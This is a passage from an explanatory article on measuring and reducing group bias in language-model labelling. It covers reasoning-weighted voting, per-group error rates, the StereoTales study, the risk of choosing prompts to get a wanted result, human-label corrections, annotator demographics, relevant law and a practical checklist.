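where a smaller τ gives more influence to the fairest reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, one attempt cites a defendant's race as a reason to expect reoffending and scores 0.70. Another relies on the limited criminal record and scores 0.93. At τ = 0.2, the setting in most of the tests, the fairer attempt gets 3.2 times the weight. At τ = 0.8 it gets only 1.3 times as much, and at τ = 0.01 the fairest attempt in effect decides alone.

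With Llama 3.2 3B, this narrowed the gaps in error rates on three tasks without a significant loss of accuracy. In predictions of reoffending, the gap in false positives between Black and white defendants fell by 25% to 75%. Gaps fell by up to 40% in detecting toxic comments and by more than 20% in inferring occupations from biographies. Accuracy on the comments also rose by about four percentage points, so the improvement didn't come only from adding guesses. But much of the gap between comments about Christians and Muslims, originally over 60 points, remained. A plain fairness instruction, tested for comparison, helped in some cases but reduced accuracy substantially.

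The scores can still favour the wrong reasoning. In one case, an attempt that used race in its final judgement scored 0.745, while one that mentioned a racial stereotype but based its answer on other evidence scored 0.744. The method weights every step equally, even those that didn't affect the answer. GPT-4o-mini also sometimes marked a step as biased merely because it named a group, so a reward model trained on its labels might penalise harmless references to a character's gender. The reward model can't penalise an influence that is missing from the written reasoning, and Arcuschin and colleagues found such omissions in their loan and hiring tests.

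### Sampling and grouping the reasoning

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering*, also collect several attempts, but try to correct the reasoning before taking a vote. In a typical setup, the model reasons about a question ten times, and a standard algorithm sorts the attempts into three clusters of similar reasoning. For each cluster, the program finds solved examples in which similar reasoning led to a biased answer, adds them to the prompt with corrected reasoning, and asks the question five more times. This takes 25 model calls per question.

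The final answer combines the new answers, weighting each cluster by its share of the original attempts:

$$P(\text{answer } a) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|C_k|}{M}\; f_k(a)$$

M is the number of original attempts, |C_k| is the number in cluster k, and f_k(a) is the share of new answers for cluster k that equal a. The algorithm printed in the paper instead multiplies each answer's new share by how often the model originally gave that answer, which can change which answer is selected. Suppose 80% of the original answers are biased and 20% are correct, and the corrected prompts change these shares to 30% and 70% in every cluster. The formula above selects the correct answer, but the printed algorithm selects the biased one because 0.8 × 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.7.

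On BBQ's questions about age, GPT-4o-mini was right 65.5% of the time when asked directly, 52.0% with a step-by-step prompt and 99.0% with the new method. Most of the new method's other results were also close to the maximum, but not all were improvements. On questions about sexual orientation, Qwen-3's accuracy fell from 91.9% with direct questions to 88.8% with the new method. BBQ can't show much of a tradeoff between fairness and accuracy, because a stereotyped answer usually counts as wrong.

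Yang and colleagues justify the method with front-door adjustment, a technique for estimating the effect of one thing on another when a hidden factor influences both. Here it requires that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning, and that the hidden bias doesn't directly influence that reasoning. Both assumptions are doubtful, because models can leave real influences out of their reasoning, and biased training data can shape the reasoning as well as the answer.

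The solved examples may explain much of the improvement. They come from BBQ, the same benchmark used for testing, and include reasoning that leads to the correct answer, so they can teach the model when the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The direct and step-by-step prompts had no solved examples. Adding the same examples to those prompts would show how much the clustering and repeated questions contribute.

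## Choosing and checking a labeller for real use

Each correction in the last section reduces only some errors, so the right one depends on what the labels are for. The choice between points on the Pareto frontier also depends on this. In the invented example, labeller A was more accurate (60% against 46%), but labeller B had a lower per-group variance (0.6 against 2.7).

### A novelist, a researcher and an employer

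A novelist who wants to know how the characters in a draft come across should choose A. If a label surprises her, she can reread the scene, which takes a few minutes. B would be wrong more than half the time, and with only a dozen characters, it would help her little that its errors are spread evenly. She should still watch for consistent biases in A, such as the shift from "low" to "neutral" in *Show, Don't Tell*.

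A researcher comparing how thousands of novels portray women and men can tolerate wrong labels as long as the errors affect both groups alike, because the result is the difference between the groups. B looks better for this purpose, although low variance alone is not enough.

An employer who decides whom to interview partly by labelling applicants "confident" needs each label to be right, because a mistake can keep someone from getting a job. Labeller A would misjudge 40 applicants in every 100, and labeller B would misjudge 54. The frontier only compares the available labellers, and here it makes sense to use neither. Even a far more accurate labeller would need to be tested for counterfactual flips, which group averages can hide.

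### How uneven errors create and hide findings

Errors that differ between groups do the most harm in the researcher's study. Suppose she labels 5,000 female and 5,000 male characters, and the novels truly portray 40% of each group as high in power. The labeller never marks a character "high" by mistake, but it misses 10% of the powerful men and 20% of the powerful women. It therefore labels 36% of the men and 32% of the women "high". She reports that fiction gives men more power, but the whole gap comes from the labeller's errors.

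By ordinary standards this is a good labeller. It labels 96% of the men and 92% of the women correctly, for a per-group variance of 4. Collecting more novels makes the false finding look more secure. With 500 characters per group, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance, but with 5,000, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 6 points.

The same labeller can also hide a real difference. If the novels portray 45% of the women and 40% of the men as powerful, the labeller marks 36% of each group "high".

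In general, if a share p_g of group g is truly "high", and the labeller says "high" for a share t_g of those characters and a share f_g of the others, the measured rate is

$$r_g = p_g\,t_g + (1-p_g)\,f_g$$

When a labeller has the same true positive rate (t) and false positive rate (f) for both groups, the measured gap between the groups is (t − f) times the true gap. If the labeller is better than guessing (t > f), its errors shrink the gap but can't create or reverse one.

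A labeller that is equally accurate for two groups can still distort the difference between them. The invented labeller P, for instance, was 80% accurate for both women and men but created a 40-point gap between them. A study of group differences therefore needs miss rates and false-alarm rates for each group, not just accuracy.

### StereoTales

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label about 650,000 short stories. Most of the team works at Giskard, a company that tests AI models. Twenty-three models wrote the stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and left the rest to the model. Three smaller models then read each story and labelled 19 attributes, including religion, education and immigration status. They wrote down their evidence first, then chose from a closed set of values that included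 "unknown". The majority answer became the label, or "unknown" if there was no majority.

The team then looked for values that were unusually common among characters with a given fixed attribute. For each value, they calculated the lift, which is its frequency among those characters divided by its frequency overall, and kept statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2. For example, characters in business, finance or law were disproportionately Jewish in stories by 12 of the 23 models.

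The paper reports labelling errors for each attribute but not for each group of characters. When the authors checked 30 English and French stories by hand, the labeller agreed with them 86.5% of the time on average, contradicted them 4.8% of the time, and answered "unknown" where they saw a value 8.7% of the time. It agreed with them about gender in all 30 stories, but on immigration status it contradicted them in 13% of stories and answered "unknown" in another 10%.

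Le Jeune and colleagues report no imbalance in "unknown" answers between the values of an attribute. But 30 stories divided among six religions is only about five each, too few to tell a 10% miss rate from a 20% one. The published error rates don't cover geographic origin or whether a character is transgender, and nobody checked the other eight languages.

The lift threshold of 2 gives some protection against uneven detection. Suppose the labeller detects a value in 90% of the relevant stories about one group and 80% of those overall. This multiplies the lift by 1.125, which isn't enough to raise a lift of 1, meaning no association, to 2. But it could raise a true lift of 1.9 to 2.1, the lift Le Jeune and colleagues report between low income and being an immigrant.

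False labels are a greater risk when a value is rare. Suppose 1% of characters in all 11 professional fields are Jewish, and the labeller wrongly adds that label to 2% of stories about financiers. The lift for financiers rises from 1 to about 2.5. The models are instructed not to infer one attribute from another, which should help. The reported lift of 8.8 between finance and Jewish characters is too large for occasional mistakes to explain, but weaker associations with rare values are less certain.

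A much larger check would take little work, because the prompts already specify one attribute of every main character. The team could calculate how often the labeller recovers "Muslim" when the prompt specified a Muslim character, and do the same for every other value. The test would be rough, since some stories may never mention the attribute.

### When the choice of labeller decides the result

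Researchers also have to choose a model and a prompt, and different choices can lead to different conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. Using 37 labelling tasks from published social science, they tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two sets of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and then with labels from 18 models, using several prompts per task.

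With the strongest models tested, the conclusion was wrong about 31% of the time. This figure gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they didn't. The team's random baseline would be wrong 62.5% of the time. The real risk may be higher because the team removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed. Newer models may do better, since more accurate models generally had lower risk.

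Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination produced a significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed it in 68.3% of cases. Yet prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, compared with 21% for the task. Careful wording is therefore a weak safeguard, and it is better to commit to a model and prompt before seeing any results.

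### Correcting an estimate with human labels

A small set of human labels can remove the bias from a comparison. *Prediction-powered inference*, as *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes it, has people label a random sample of the texts and uses the machine's mistakes on that sample to adjust its estimate for the whole collection. For group g, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_g = \bar H_g + \lambda\left(\bar M_g^{\text{all}} - \bar M_g^{\text{sample}}\right)$$

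Here H is the average human label in the sample, and the two M terms are the average machine labels in the whole collection and in the sample. The estimate uses only the human labels at λ = 0, while at λ = 1 it is the machine's average over the whole collection plus the average correction found in the sample. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased if the sample is random and its selection doesn't depend on earlier results.

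The table applies this to the example in which women and men are equally powerful, with 200 human labels per group and λ = 1:

| Method | Expected gap | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels only | 4 points | 2.1 to 5.9 |
| Human labels only | 0 points | −9.6 to 9.6 |
| Machine labels, corrected for each group | 0 points | −5.0 to 5.0 |

The analyst has to correct each group separately. A single correction for everyone would add six points to both rates, giving 42% and 38%, and would not remove the false gap.

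The correction can also reverse the choice between A and B. Once it has removed the bias, the interval's width depends mainly on how often the machine and human labels differ. The researcher may then prefer the more accurate labeller, even if its errors are less balanced.

Correction widens the interval, so the corrected study in the example would usually miss a real gap of four points. In practice, Baumann and colleagues found that corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. They also found that 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% for human and machine labels combined without a correction. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) adds that keeping the model's probability for every label, instead of only its top choice, can affect how precise the corrected estimate is.

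### Using human labels to train a classifier

Another use of human labels is to fine-tune a model, or train it further on the task. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting on 12 English datasets. The models had to classify each text as biased or not and identify which of nine characteristics, such as gender, race or age, it targeted. "Reweighted" training counts rarer kinds of example more heavily.

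| Labeller | F1, biased or not | False alarms | Largest gap in miss rates between characteristics | Gap for texts targeting gender and race together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 0.83 | 52.7% | 43.3 points | 26.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ten examples | 0.89 | 55.7% | 27.4 points | 8.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, ten examples | 0.87 | 55.2% | 19.9 points | 9.7 points |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 20.3% | 31.2 points | 56.4 points |
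| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned and reweighted | 0.94 | 22.5% | 20.8 points | 30.5 points |

(The last column compares miss rates on these texts with those on texts targeting only gender or only race, and gives the larger difference.)

The fine-tuned model, DeBERTa, was more accurate and raised far fewer false alarms, although it is much smaller and took about a fifth of the time per text. Majumdar and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning makes detection more even across characteristics. Their results support this for false alarms, but less clearly for misses. Without reweighting, DeBERTa's gap in miss rates across characteristics was larger than that of either prompted model when given examples. With reweighting, it was about the same as Qwen's. DeBERTa was also much worse at texts that target gender and race together.

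The prompted models are now old, so the accuracy comparison may not hold for current ones. The fine-tuned models also had the advantage of thousands of training examples from the same datasets used in the test. A researcher with only a few hundred labels has to divide them between training the model and correcting for its errors, because a model looks too accurate when it is checked on its own training examples. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) studies how to divide the labels when each is used for only one of these purposes.

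### Whose judgement counts as correct

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, but people disagree about what is offensive or powerful, partly along demographic lines. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whose ratings models reproduce. They had 23 open models rate the politeness, intimacy or offensiveness of texts, then scored from 0 to 1 how similar each model's distribution of ratings was to those of different groups of annotators.

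Without a demographic profile in the prompt, the models' labels best matched those of White, college-educated annotators. All the base models (those not trained to follow instructions) and most of the instruction-tuned models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian annotators. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. If a project's annotators are mostly White graduates, a model that tends to label as they do will look more accurate than it would if checked against other people's labels.

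Telling the model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't reliably fix this. Black annotators rated offensiveness 0.052 above the overall average on a 0-to-1 scale, but giving the instruction-tuned models a Black profile raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. With the Black profile, these models matched Black annotators less well than with no profile. Each text had only about six ratings, so the results are more reliable as averages than for any single text.

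A better approach is to recruit annotators from the relevant groups and estimate each group's view separately. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) does this for three age groups. Confidence intervals based on GPT-5.2's offensiveness ratings alone contained the age group's true average only 12% to 53% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 95% after correction with human ratings.

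The team also tried collecting more human ratings from the groups the model predicted worst, mainly people aged 50 and over. This reduced the average error for that age group from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points on politeness and from 5.6 to 5.2 on offensiveness. But the average error across all ages rose from 6.4 to 7.1 on politeness and from 3.9 to 6.0 on offensiveness. Choosing whom to ask for ratings can therefore also involve a tradeoff between accuracy for the worst-predicted group and overall accuracy.

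The same question applies to how *StereoTales* decided which associations were harmful. Its 247 raters all lived in the United Kingdom, and 89.9% were White. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a single country for consistency and acknowledge that the panel may miss stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere. The models that wrote the stories could not replace a broader panel, because they rated associations involving gender as more harmful than the human raters did, and those involving religion, income and immigration status as less harmful.

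### Legal arguments about the frontier

An organisation will struggle to justify its choice of labeller if another is fairer and just as accurate. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, make a similar argument about US constitutional law, which requires a government body that classifies people by race to show that its method is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. They argue that a model off the Pareto frontier could be fairer without losing accuracy, and so is "arguably, not the least restrictive means".

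The main objection is that the better model may be unlawful. Ho and Xiang imagine a hiring model that counts elective computer science courses. The count predicts job performance for the majority group but not for a minority whose members felt unwelcome in those courses. A model given each applicant's group can adjust for this difference and be both fairer and more accurate. But US courts have increasingly held that the law shouldn't classify people by race, even to help a disadvantaged group. In 2003, the Supreme Court struck down a university's practice of giving minority applicants 20 extra points out of 150. Its 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard strengthened this objection.

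A correction that uses different cut-offs for different groups is especially open to legal challenge. A word list that hides the group from the second model is easier to defend because it applies the same rule to everyone. Ho and Xiang think the best legal basis for explicit adjustments is the case law on government contracts, which allows an adjustment when there is strong evidence that the organisation itself discriminated in the past and the adjustment is proportionate to that discrimination.

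Whether a labeller is on the frontier can also depend on the fairness measure, the alternatives tested and chance, so it is weak evidence for either side in a dispute.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how they are used. Its high-risk list includes selecting and evaluating job applicants, managing workers, admitting and assessing students, and deciding on public benefits, credit, and life or health insurance. It also covers certain uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, emergency services, policing, migration, courts and elections. The employer's labeller would normally be high-risk, but the novelist's tool and the study of fiction would not. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list.

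Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for possible bias, allow for human oversight and, where appropriate, state how well the system performs for specific groups. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

### A checklist

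1. Write down what the labels are for and which mistakes would do the most harm. If a wrong label could cost someone a job or a loan, get legal advice before testing anything.
2. Decide whose judgement is the reference, recruit annotators from those groups and keep their individual ratings.
3. Have them label a random sample of the real texts. To measure a 20% miss rate with a standard error of two points, you need 400 truly "high" cases in each group.
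4. Test several labellers on the same sample, including a plain direct prompt and the random-replacement baseline.
5. For each group, report coverage, misses and false alarms, with intervals. Add a flip test on matched texts, including a control that changes an irrelevant detail.
6. Fix the model version, prompt and answer format before running the main analysis, and disclose every combination you tried.
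7. When comparing groups, correct each group's estimate separately. When judging individuals, have a person review the original text before acting on the label.
8. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of text changes.
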